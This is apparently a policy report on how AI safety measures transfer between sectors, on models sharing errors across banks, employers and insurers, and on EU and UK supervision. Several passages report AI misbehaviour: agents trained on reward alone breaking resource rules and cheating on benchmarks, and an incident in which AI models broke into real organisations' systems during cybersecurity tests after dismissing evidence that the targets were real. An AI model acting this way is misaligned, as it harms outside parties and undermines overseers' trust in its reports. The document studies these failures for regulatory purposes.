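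In the most relevant experiment, both copies trained only on repairing software and reporting the results. Shen then gave them a new kind of task, sharing limited resources between jobs. The copy trained on reward alone broke the rules for profit in 28 of 62 attempts (45.2%), compared with 17 of 62 (27.4%) for the copy trained with the penalty. The penalty-trained copy also did more useful work when the rules allowed it extra resources, so it had not simply become more cautious.

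The experiment compares two ways of training, so it doesn't show that the penalty lowered a single model's violation rate from 45.2% to 27.4%. The sample is also small. If we treat the attempts as independent, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. A bank would not deploy an agent that broke its spending rules in more than a quarter of attempts. The experiment is evidence that safety training can carry over, but weaker evidence that it carries over well enough.

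Some of Shen's other tests showed larger gains. Shen trained another pair of copies on resource tasks, then tested them on a kind of task their training had not included, in which the rules on evidence changed partway through. Shen set these tasks in warehousing, financial settlement, manufacturing and public services, but built all four versions from one underlying task by changing the descriptions and the names of the tools. The copy trained with the penalty completed the tasks safely more often than the copy trained on reward alone, by 12.5 to 50 percentage points. The result suggests that the model learned more than the wording of its training tasks. However, the experiment used the same rules in all four settings, while a real warehouse and a real bank have different rules.

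Rule-breaking carried over too. On one resource task, training on reward alone raised the amount of work done under restricted permissions from 0.675 to 0.908 on a scale of 0 to 1, but it also raised the share of attempts that broke a rule from 27% to 75%. Anyone measuring only the work would have considered the training a success. Shen also reports that, on an outside benchmark, the share of attempts flagged for cheating rose from 32% to 68% after reward-only training on the software task. This example covers only 25 selected tasks, so it shows that the problem can spread but not how often it does.

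Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) reported the most encouraging results in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*. They trained a defence for AI agents on examples from one family of software tools, then tested it on eight other families. Fewer than 7% of attacks succeeded with the new tools, and the agents still carried out legitimate work. In the paper's main comparison, between 20% and 34% of attacks succeeded against the strongest competing defence.

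The defence applies to families of tools rather than industries, which may help in practice because hospitals and banks both use databases and file systems. It doesn't require specialist knowledge, such as medicine, so it may fail to detect a harm that only a doctor or a compliance officer would notice. It also has to run inside the model, so a firm could add it only to a model whose internal workings it can access.

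### Can a general safety score replace sector tests?

Testing in every sector is expensive, so a regulator might hope to rely on one general score. Poly-Guard's published results allow a rough check of whether that would work. If we rank its 19 guardrails by their F1 scores on social media messages and again by their F1 scores in finance, the rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.92. A correlation of 1 means the orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

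The general score is quite informative. Seven guardrails scored below 39 out of 100 on social media messages, and none of them scored above 24 in finance. A bank could reasonably use a general test to rule out the weakest guardrails before paying for a specialised test.

A buyer could not use a guardrail's score on social media messages to predict how well it would work in finance. The larger version of ShieldGemma scored 38.7 on social media messages and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail scored 39.1, so a buyer would have thought them about equally good. In finance, ShieldGemma scored 1.9 and Bedrock scored 64.1.

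The ranking also holds up partly because Poly-Guard's tests all share the same design and contain the same sort of rule-breaking. In the Bloomberg team's tests, the ranking on general topics had zero correlation with the ranking on requests for recommendations. On violence, weapons and similar topics, AEGIS had the highest recall, followed by ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and the original Llama Guard. On requests for recommendations, Llama Guard 3 came first and ShieldGemma last. Four guardrails are too few to prove much, but a bank that chose AEGIS for its general score would have caught 5% of these requests, compared with 32% for Llama Guard 3.

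A change that makes a product worse can also raise its general score. Chawla and colleagues' repair would improve almost any measure of refusals, including for the specialist models a hospital or bank might use, but the product would answer fewer ordinary questions. A sector test with a good set of harmless questions would reveal this problem. The Bloomberg team used only 649 such questions to show that ShieldGemma's new instructions were unusable.

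### What predicts transfer

The name of a subject is a poor guide to whether safeguards and training will carry over to another. Money laundering and investment advice both belong to finance, yet a guardrail can work well for one and be useless for the other. Training a model on wrong answers about careers made its answers about medical emergencies worse, even though the two subjects have little in common.

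It is more useful to ask whether the training included the judgement that the new setting requires. Llama Guard 3 learned from a list of categories that covers specialised advice, including financial advice. It caught 32% of requests for recommendations, far more than the other three did with their usual instructions, but still well short of what a bank would need. A category with the right name is therefore not enough. A buyer can ask for the definition behind each category and check whether it includes the buyer's own rule. This is a practical version of Pearl and Bareinboim's question about what has to stay the same between two settings.

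Safeguards also carry over less well where the dangerous knowledge and the useful knowledge are the same. After a gentler form of the repair developed by Arazzi and colleagues, the model often answered harmful legal questions with irrelevant legal boilerplate, which was useless but harmless. It still gave substantive answers to dangerous chemistry questions, refusing only 40% of them. A stronger repair raised the refusal rate to 77% in chemistry, and from 76% to 96% in medicine. A regulator with a limited budget might therefore concentrate its testing on chemistry and similar subjects, where a model can't make an expert answer harmless by changing the topic.

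For some lessons, using the same model matters more than being in the same industry. Paulo and colleagues estimated how much each piece of bad advice in the training data contributed to misalignment. Estimates made using a given model were generally the best guide to which examples to remove from that model's training data. Repeated estimates on the same model ranked the examples similarly, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for careers and education. A hospital that had cleaned up its training data could give a useful list of harmful examples to a bank with the same model, but the list might be of little use to another hospital with a different model.

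Model size is not a reliable predictor. The smaller Granite Guardian model beat the larger one in finance, law and education, and Paulo and colleagues found no simple relationship between a model's size and how well its estimates worked for others.

A repair can also carry over only in part. Training on correct health advice removed nearly all the broad misalignment from the OpenAI model that had been trained on insecure code. But that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the copy repaired with correct code. A supplier could fix a model with examples from one industry, see its general safety score recover, and still sell customers in another industry a model with the original fault.

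## Failures that many sectors share at once

Suppose a bank, an employer and an insurer each use AI to screen applications, and each wrongly rejects 5% of applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three wrongly reject the same person is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If all three products rely on one model that errs on the same people, the chance is 1 in 20. The table shows the results for a million people who apply to all three.

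| | Independent errors | One model, same people |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in each sector's pilot | 5% | 5% |
| Total wrongful rejections | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | 142,625 | 50,000 |
| People wrongly rejected by all three | 125 | 50,000 |

Each pilot would report the same 5% error rate in both cases. Comparing the three reports wouldn't reveal the overlap, which could be anywhere from nobody to one person in 20. Finding it requires knowing which people each institution rejected, but each sector pilot records only its own decisions.

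The shared model causes no more wrongful rejections in total, but they fall on about a third as many people, each of whom is rejected three times. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) argue that this concentration is a harm in itself. Someone turned down for one job or loan can usually try elsewhere, but someone turned down by every employer or lender can't take part in society as an equal. By that reasoning, the harm in this example would be much worse if the same model were also common within each sector, because the next bank would reject the applicant too.

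*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) sets out the philosopher Kathleen Creel's argument that people excluded by a shared algorithm could reasonably object to it if an easily adopted alternative would reduce exclusion rather than shift it to other people. Creel's preferred alternative is for individual firms to make some of their decisions at random. That could work for job interviews, which are scarce anyway, but a clinic could not safely randomise the doses in its notes.

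### Why shared parts can produce shared failures

Bommasani and colleagues measure concentration by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share we would expect if the errors were independent:

Concentration = (share failed by all) ÷ (product of the separate failure rates)

A ratio of 1 means the overlap is no greater than chance. In the shared-model example, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.000125, or 400. The ratio doesn't show how many people are affected. If the shared model improved and wrongly rejected only 1% of people, the ratio would rise to 10,000 even though the harm had fallen by four fifths. A regulator would therefore need the share of people failed by all three as well as the ratio.

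The researchers tested whether systems that share parts fail the same people more often. In one experiment, they used US census records to train three simple models, which predicted whether a person had a job, their income relative to the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same people's records or each on different people's. The models' errors generally overlapped more when they shared records, with some exceptions. Each model's error rate was nearly the same either way, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

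The results for shared models were less clear. The team built image classifiers either from scratch or on CLIP, a general-purpose vision model. Contrary to the team's expectations, the classifiers built from scratch had the most concentrated errors. Among systems built on the same general model, those that only added a thin final layer had more errors in common than those that fine-tuned the whole model. The same was true of language models. This suggests that a bank and a hospital that use a model almost as supplied may share more of its failures than two firms that retrain it heavily. But the experiments used small models from before ChatGPT, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

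*Monoculture Robust Learning*, by Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), describes one way that models' failures can overlap. Suppose that one qualified applicant in 10,000 has an unusual background, and that a developer trains three models on the same 10,000 records. There is a 37% chance that the records include nobody with that background, in which case all three models may reject such people. If each model had its own 10,000 records, the chance that all three sets lacked such people would be about 5%. Retraining on the same records from a different random starting point wouldn't help, because the records would still include nobody with that background.

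A shared algorithm can also lead to worse decisions overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiters or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's recruiters. The firms hire in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next person on the same list, which may contain mistakes. It would benefit from an independent ranking by its own recruiters.

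Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, yet both would hire better people if neither used it. For example, if your rival uses the algorithm and it is just accurate enough that you would do equally well with it or your recruiters, only your rival's choice affects how well you hire. When your rival hires first, its more accurate choice leaves you a weaker pool than its recruiters would have left.

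Shared algorithms don't always reduce the quality of hiring. A nearly perfect algorithm would find the two best candidates, and the loss occurs only when the algorithm's advantage over recruiters is modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses a different model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result also doesn't extend directly to our bank, employer and insurer, because they don't compete for the same person, and the danger in that case is to the people whom all three reject.

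### How often models make the same mistake

The three institutions might hope to avoid this danger by buying from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different the available models really are. They used three sets of data:

| Data | Models | Items per model | Agreement when both models are wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
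|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a public leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 multiple-choice questions | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 multiple-choice questions | 42% | 13% |
| CVs matched with job descriptions | 20 | 1,800 pairs | Measured differently | |

The researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. Models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies, by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face. These differences are small compared with the overall level of agreement, so changing supplier may offer less protection than a buyer would expect. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

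Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants, leaving 75% with no interview. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable, so these figures don't measure how many people were wrongly rejected.

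In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could accept only one job. When firms shared a model, the strongest applicants were less likely to be hired than when firms used language models in other ways. But the people who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. Firms did best when they used the latest models from different companies. These models made fairly similar errors but were more accurate, which suggests that variety is not always worth a loss of accuracy.

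*Monocultural Biases*, by Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), looked at where the agreement comes from. The researchers asked ten models to choose between two applicants at a time for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model to make it more useful. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model had decided which applicants to favour by coin toss, the share would have been about 1%.

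Most of the increase seems legitimate, because the refined models agreed more about applicants' skills and experience. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants. After post-training, applicants over 40 had an exclusion rate of about 20%, compared with 14.5% for younger ones. An employer auditing one model might see only a modest bias against older applicants, and the audit couldn't show that another employer's model had the same bias. The applicants were short, artificial profiles, so the percentages may not apply to real hiring.

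Errors also overlap in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions about world events to three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now several generations old. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and describes the three models as effectively one source.

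That conclusion is too strong. Spiro measures an error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if caution was all they had in common. The study also finds that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, which is better evidence of a common fault.

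Spiro also checked whether human forecasters on the same website had moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT appeared, and found no detectable effect. This is mildly reassuring for institutions that rely on human reviewers, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Its forecasters were also unusually skilled, and a busy loan officer might defer to a model more readily.

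### Shared models or hard cases?

Models may fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. If every model errs on 41% of the 10% of applicants who have unusual records, and on only 1% of the rest, the average error rate is still 5%. Three institutions using unrelated models would then all wrongly reject the same person in about 1 in 145 cases, 55 times the rate of 1 in 8,000 expected if the models' errors were independent.

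*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, by Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), shows how much this matters. Garg worked on the study of correlated errors and Raghavan on the original theory, so the criticism comes partly from people who helped establish the concern. The three researchers reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. The method treats a tempting wrong answer as part of the difficulty. Only agreement beyond what these estimates predict counts as evidence that models are too alike.

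With this baseline, the excess agreement on Helm was much smaller, and for some pairs of models it was slightly negative. The researchers also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. An estimate of how similar models are therefore depends on the analyst's choice of baseline.

But the low figure for Helm may also be misleading. The method infers which questions are hard from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions they miss will look hard and the results won't show the blind spot. OpenAI's models seemed almost unrelated when the researchers analysed them alone, but similarities among them became visible as the researchers added models from other companies.

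Jo and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right for HELM. The Hugging Face data covered a wider range of developers and gave a clearer answer. The models fell into groups that seemed to reflect who had built them and how, rather than whether they were better at mathematics or reading. Jo and colleagues conclude that some real monoculture remains in that data.

A person whom all three institutions reject is harmed equally whether the cause is a shared model or an unusual record that every model handles badly, but the remedy differs. If the shared model is at fault, a regulator could encourage institutions to use different ones. That would do little for records that are hard for every model, and it would be better to have a person review those. Published measurements show that models often fail together, but not how much of the overlap would disappear if institutions stopped sharing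 models.

### One supplier in every sector

Shared suppliers create a simpler risk, which doesn't depend on any statistical baseline. If a clinic, a bank and a newsroom rent the same model and it stops working, all three lose it at once.

ChatGPT outages have coincided with changes in trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices, according to a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) cited in the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). This suggests that enough investors were relying on ChatGPT for an outage to affect the market. Anyone using ChatGPT in a hospital or newsroom at the time would have lost it too, but the paper measured only trading.

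A pilot can test what happens in an outage by switching the model off for an hour, but the result may be too optimistic. Suppose ten firms all plan to move to the same backup supplier, which has spare capacity for three of them. Each firm's test will succeed because the other nine aren't using the backup that day. In a real outage that hits all ten, seven will find it full.

A faulty update can be harder to recognise than an outage because the product still works, only less well. Health developers in the AI Airlock described changes of this kind in models they had bought. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a group that advises on AI in British finance similarly described having little control over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. They saw this as a possible source of correlated risk. These are the members' views, not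 the Bank's.

Suppose an update raises the bank's error rate from 5% to 8% and doubles the number of invented details in the clinic's notes. The bank may blame its new product terms, and the clinic may blame a group of new doctors. Both explanations are plausible until someone notices that the problems began on the same day.

Security flaws can spread in the same way, since an attack that works on one product may work on others with the same parts. The consortium's members pointed out that firms with different models can still share such weaknesses, because the models may depend on the same systems. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged in July 2026 that progress in AI had significantly increased the risks to financial stability from cyber attacks and operational failures. One reason is that the most advanced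 models are getting better at exploiting software flaws.

Financial authorities have studied dependence on AI suppliers in some depth. The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* in April 2025 that relying on a small number of AI providers could disrupt vital services, and that firms using similar AI for trading could take similar positions and amplify a shock. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reported in October 2025 that the markets for AI chips, cloud computing, training data and models are all concentrated. Some companies supply both the model and the computers that run it, so a bank and an insurer that use different models may still depend on the same data centre.

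The Board reported that financial firms seemed to be making limited use of generative AI for critical work, and that there was little evidence of AI causing markets to move together. But authorities were poorly placed to find such evidence, because only a few of the 28 that answered the Board's survey collected data on whether AI was making firms behave alike.

Britain has legal powers to supervise suppliers that are critical to its financial system. In April 2026, it had still not used these powers, and a minister told Parliament that the government expected to name the first suppliers that year, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). This supervision might also make a supplier more reliable for hospitals, but its purpose is to protect finance.

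Using more suppliers has drawbacks. The Financial Stability Board notes that large providers can improve a firm's resilience and cyber security, and that few financial firms could afford to build such models themselves. A developer that serves everyone can also correct a flaw for all its users at once. For a small clinic, one well-run supplier may be safer than two that it can't monitor properly, even though a failure at that supplier would affect many other clinics on the same day.

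### Data that would reveal shared failures

Finding these risks would first require knowing which organisations depend on the same model. A register could list each deployer's model, exact version and cloud provider, with the date of every change. The Financial Stability Board suggests that authorities count how many financial institutions use each widely used model, and how many critical services depend on a single supplier. The same counts would be useful in health and media, particularly if every sector used the same names for models and versions. The bank and the clinic could use the register's dates to discover that their problems began with the same update.

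A register shows where failures might overlap. To find out whether they do, testers have to give several systems the same cases and record every result. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, using records from an earlier audit. Between 2020 and 2022, auditors had run eleven datasets through commercial AI services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Because the services had processed the same images, recordings and texts, the researchers could count the cases that every competing service got wrong.

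Testers could check whether a bank, an employer and an insurer make errors on the same people by inventing 1,000 people and giving each one a loan application, a CV and an insurance form. Suppose each institution wrongly rejected 5% of them. If all three shared a model that always erred on the same people, about 50 of the 1,000 would be wrongly rejected by all three. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 1 in 8,000, so there would probably be none. However, by the rule of three, finding none would still be consistent with a true rate of 0.3%, which is 24 times the independent rate. Testers would need about 24,000 invented people to show that the true rate was no higher than 1 in 8,000.

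Using invented people also avoids a privacy problem. Bommasani and colleagues note that privacy rules may make it difficult or impossible to trace a real person's treatment across several institutions. Results for whole groups are easier to obtain, but they can hide errors that fall repeatedly on the same people. In the census experiment, errors were noticeably concentrated on particular individuals even when figures for racial groups showed almost no concentration.

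To find out whether shared failures come from a shared model or from hard cases, testers could replace the model in one or two of the products, leave everything else unchanged, and rerun the same cases. A sharp fall in the number of people rejected by all three would suggest that the shared model was the cause. If the number barely changed, the cases might be hard for every model, or the replacements might have the same weakness as the original. Jo and colleagues recommend including models from a range of developers and checking whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable baselines.

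Some of this work would take little extra effort, because leaderboards already test hundreds of models on the same questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that leaderboard operators should routinely publish how often models fail together. They also note that New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but that few studies examine several firms using the same algorithm. Bone and colleagues want regulators to use standard audits so that firms' biases can be compared.

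Sector pilots could help identify shared failures by running a common set of cases before they finish. They would need to record the model version and the result for each case. A bank and an insurer could then compare the cases their models got wrong and find the overlap, which they couldn't do with overall error rates alone.

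## Harms outside every sector's remit, and who could test for them

A common set of test cases would help a bank and an insurer find the faults they share, but only if both were running pilots. Some harms never come up in a sector pilot. People ask general assistants such as ChatGPT for medical, financial and legal advice, although nobody sells them as medical, financial or legal products. Other harms come from what the model can do, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and the victims may never have used an AI product.

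### Advice from a general assistant

Someone might ask ChatGPT whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood pressure tablets, whether to move their savings into a fund, and whether a landlord can keep their deposit. In Britain, each answer can fall outside sector rules for a different reason. The maker of a general assistant declares no medical purpose, so medical device law generally doesn't cover the assistant. A firm needs authorisation to advise people on investments as a business, but it is less clear when a chatbot's reply to a passing question counts as such advice. In England and Wales, almost anyone can give legal advice, because the law reserves only a few tasks, such as conducting a court case, for authorised lawyers.

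These conversations far outnumber anything a pilot has studied. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, reports that about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. In its sample, 5.7% of messages were about health, fitness, beauty or self-care. At that rate, roughly a billion messages a week would fall in this category, though many were probably about exercise or skin care. In January 2026, OpenAI reported in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health care. The trial of AI Consult in Nairobi covered 39,849 clinic visits in total.

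OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing wide use, and neither figure measures how good the answers were. If one person in 1,000 received a seriously misleading answer, that would be 40,000 people a day. But many of them may have had no doctor to ask, so a fair test would compare using the assistant with what they would have done otherwise.

A sector's own safeguards can push people towards general assistants. Suppose a bank piloting a chatbot tightens it until it refuses every question about which fund to buy. If 1,000 customers a month get a refusal, 600 of them ask a general assistant, and 5% of those receive bad advice, then 30 customers a month are badly advised. None of them appear in the pilot's results, so a regulator who saw only those results would think the stricter guardrail had removed the risk.

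People often raise mental health with general assistants, and one regulator has started work on the subject. In November 2026, the MHRA announced a new sandbox to explore how to evaluate and regulate the safety of digital mental health technologies (MHRA, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026). This should help with products that their makers present as mental health tools. General assistants will be harder to reach this way, because a sandbox depends on firms that want a regulator's help, and a developer that claims no medical purpose has little reason to apply.

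The scheme could still help test general assistants. If clinicians wrote a good set of test conversations and marked which replies were safe, anyone could put them to ChatGPT, much as the broadcasters did with their news questions. Some tests would have to involve members of the public, because a model that does well alone may not help the people who use it. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people with a model did no better than people who relied on their usual resources.

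### Hazards that belong to the model

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Even a perfectly run AI Airlock would teach the MHRA almost nothing about these harms, because people who use AI for purposes such as fraud don't do so as doctors or patients in a clinical trial.

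An AI agent can also harm strangers while doing an assigned task. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and acted recklessly to complete the task. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything and more safeguards are running.

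The organisations that suffered these break-ins had no part in the tests. Sector pilots are not designed to find this kind of harm, because they measure effects on a firm's own customers, patients or readers. A bank testing an agent that reconciles accounts would record whether the accounts balanced, but it might never learn that the agent had used somebody else's password to fetch a missing figure.

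### The case for testing the model centrally

Testing whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon requires specialists who know which steps are difficult, and some of that knowledge is secret. A government can bring those specialists together in one team. A media regulator has no such staff, and it would be dangerous for ten regulators each to keep a file of questions about making pathogens.

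Safeguards in individual products give little protection against a person who can choose between products. If 200 applications were built on a model that knows something dangerous, and each had an independent 2% chance of a serious hole in its safeguards, there would be a 98% chance that at least one had such a hole, and a determined person needs only one. Testing all 200 would be slow, and new applications would keep appearing. Teaching the model to refuse, or removing the dangerous knowledge from it, would protect most of the applications at once, although a supplier's fine-tuning could undo some of that protection.

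Central testing is also better at finding rare failures. If ten sectors each run 300 trials on their own products without a failure, each can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 1%. If all 3,000 trials had tested one version of the model for the same behaviour, the limit would be 0.1%. A central tester with an automated test could run 30,000 trials and lower the limit to 0.01%, which no pilot so far has come close to.

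Developers can also give a central tester access that banks and clinics don't get. The tester can study the model before its release, with the usual filters switched off, and perhaps examine its internal activity for warning signs like the "toxic persona" pattern. If the tester finds a fault, the developer can correct it before anyone builds on the model. By the time a pilot finds the same fault, several industries may already be using the model.

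The usual objection, that risk depends on context, is weakest for the most serious hazards. Working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous whether they come from a clinic's note-taker or a bank's chatbot. Context is the reason the FCA and the AI Verify Foundation concentrate on applications.

### What a central test would miss

Whether most advice does harm depends on who receives it. Ibuprofen is safe for most adults but risky for someone with kidney disease, who may not think to mention it. An answer about ending a tenancy may be right in England and wrong in Scotland. To include such cases, a central tester would need doctors and housing lawyers to help write them and mark the answers.

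A central test of everyday advice would also have few questions on each subject. Ten thousand questions spread evenly across 50 subjects would give each only 200. If a model had no failures on 200 questions about tenancies, its true failure rate on that subject could still be 1.5%, by the rule of three.

Context can matter even for hazards that come from the model itself. Anthropic regularly tests its models before release, but those tests had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted area. The company has since added one and describes building tests that represent real use as "an open research problem". A central tester therefore needs reports from users, who will run into situations it did not think of.

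It would make sense to divide the work of testing general assistants. A health regulator could supply the test conversations and the clinicians to mark them, since the central tester has no clinicians. The central tester could then run the conversations on each new model before release, when the regulator has no access. Both parts depend on an institution that lets the two bodies share findings.

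### The EU's supervision of models and systems

In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the single body that supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Act covers developers outside the EU if they place a model on the EU market, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Developers have extra duties if their model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm through the products built on it. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Office can evaluate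 a model itself if the developer's information is inadequate or to investigate a systemic risk.

Under a voluntary code of practice from 2025, these developers should always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Wrong medical advice isn't on that list, although developers should also look for other systemic risks. The EU's version of central testing has legal force, but developers do most of the testing, and it concentrates on hazards that come from the model itself.

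In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the deadline for national sandboxes to August 2027. It also made the AI Office the only supervisor under the Act for any system whose maker also made the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker. The Office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

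Exceptions apply mainly where a specialised authority already supervises the field. They cover critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, regulated products such as medical devices, and certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

| Product | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| General assistant from the model's own developer | AI Office |
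| Recruitment tool from the model's own developer | AI Office |
| Medical device from the model's own developer | National authority |
| Clinic's note-taker from another supplier | National authority |
| Bank's own system for scoring loan applicants | National financial supervisor |

General assistants in the EU, unlike those in Britain, now have a single supervisor, the AI Office. But the Office can enforce only the AI Act, which has few rules on the quality of advice. The Act doesn't classify a general assistant as high-risk just because people ask it about their health. The assistant's maker must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but doesn't have to show that its answers about ibuprofen, for example, are right.

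### How a finding would reach the AI Office

The main duties for high-risk AI systems will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. From then on, if the clinic's note-taker counts as high-risk, the clinic will have to tell the supplier about any serious incident, and the supplier will have to tell a national authority, which notifies the Commission. If the note-taker is also a medical device, the supplier will instead report injuries to patients under device law and use the AI Act's channel only for breaches of fundamental rights.

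The Act doesn't require the supplier to tell the model's developer. The developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it may not hear about them. Smaller faults, such as a tendency to invent details, may not count as serious incidents.

Information passes more reliably from model developers to the companies that build on their models than it does in reverse. Developers have to describe their model's abilities and limits to these companies. A company that makes a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its model supplier about what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The European Union's 2026 regulation added fines for breaking that duty. The same agreement could easily require the company to report faults to the supplier.

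If a national authority stops a sandbox test because nobody can reduce a serious risk, it must inform the AI Office. Otherwise, the Commission can read a firm's exit report only with the firm's consent. National authorities also send the AI Office an annual report summarising lessons, but it may leave out the model version and the steps needed to reproduce a fault.

If a national authority suspects that a system supervised by the AI Office breaks the Act, it can ask the Office to investigate. The request has to set out the facts and the rules at issue, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. This could work for a clear breach, but it is less suitable for a chatbot that invents refund policies. Inventing policies may not break any rule in the Act, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the Office responds.

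When a high-risk system under the Office's supervision causes a serious incident, the maker reports it to the Office, which must promptly inform the authority in the country where the maker or its legal representative is based. If a recruitment tool harmed applicants in Spain and its maker's legal representative was in Ireland, this rule would require the Office to inform the Irish authority, but not the Spanish one or any employment regulator.

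The regulation also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to set up its own sandbox. The Commission originally proposed that the Office do this "as from 2028", according to a document from the Council of the EU, but the final text gives no date. The sandbox would be open only to systems that the Office supervises, so a start-up that builds a note-taker on another company's model would not qualify. Smaller companies would get priority, although few of them train general-purpose models.

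This sandbox could still be the best place in the EU to test the advice that general assistants give. The Office would have to work closely with other authorities, especially when a test involved other EU laws. A health regulator could then help examine an assistant's medical answers with the developer present and able to correct them. However, the participating developers would again be volunteers.

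### Britain's AI Growth Lab

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and seems unlikely to get one soon. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that the government's legislative programme in May contained no dedicated AI bill. In December, the government was putting international agreement first and hoped to use its 2027 G20 presidency to set common standards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*).

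The UK has a central government body, the AI Security Institute, that tests new AI systems and studies their risks. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it in October. Because no AI law backs the Institute, it relies on developers to let it examine their models before release.

In October 2025, the UK government proposed the AI Growth Lab, a sandbox for testing AI products across the whole economy that could relax legal requirements during a trial. RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab* describes two possible designs, a central Lab under the government and separate Labs under regulators. A central Lab would be more likely to notice the same model failing in two industries, while separate Labs would know their own industries better but might not share their findings.

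So far, the AI Growth Lab exists only in an advisory version, which the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* announced in June 2026. Four regulators give advice, but the rules stay the same and taking part does not count as approval. Find Grant's *AI Growth Lab* says participants receive no funding and no "safe harbour", or promise of protection from enforcement. Applications closed on 27 September, according to the SRA's *Applications open for government's Advisory AI Growth Lab in legal services*. Legal Futures' *Legal services lead way as government’s first AI Growth Lab* reported that the government planned to extend the scheme to other sectors later in the year.

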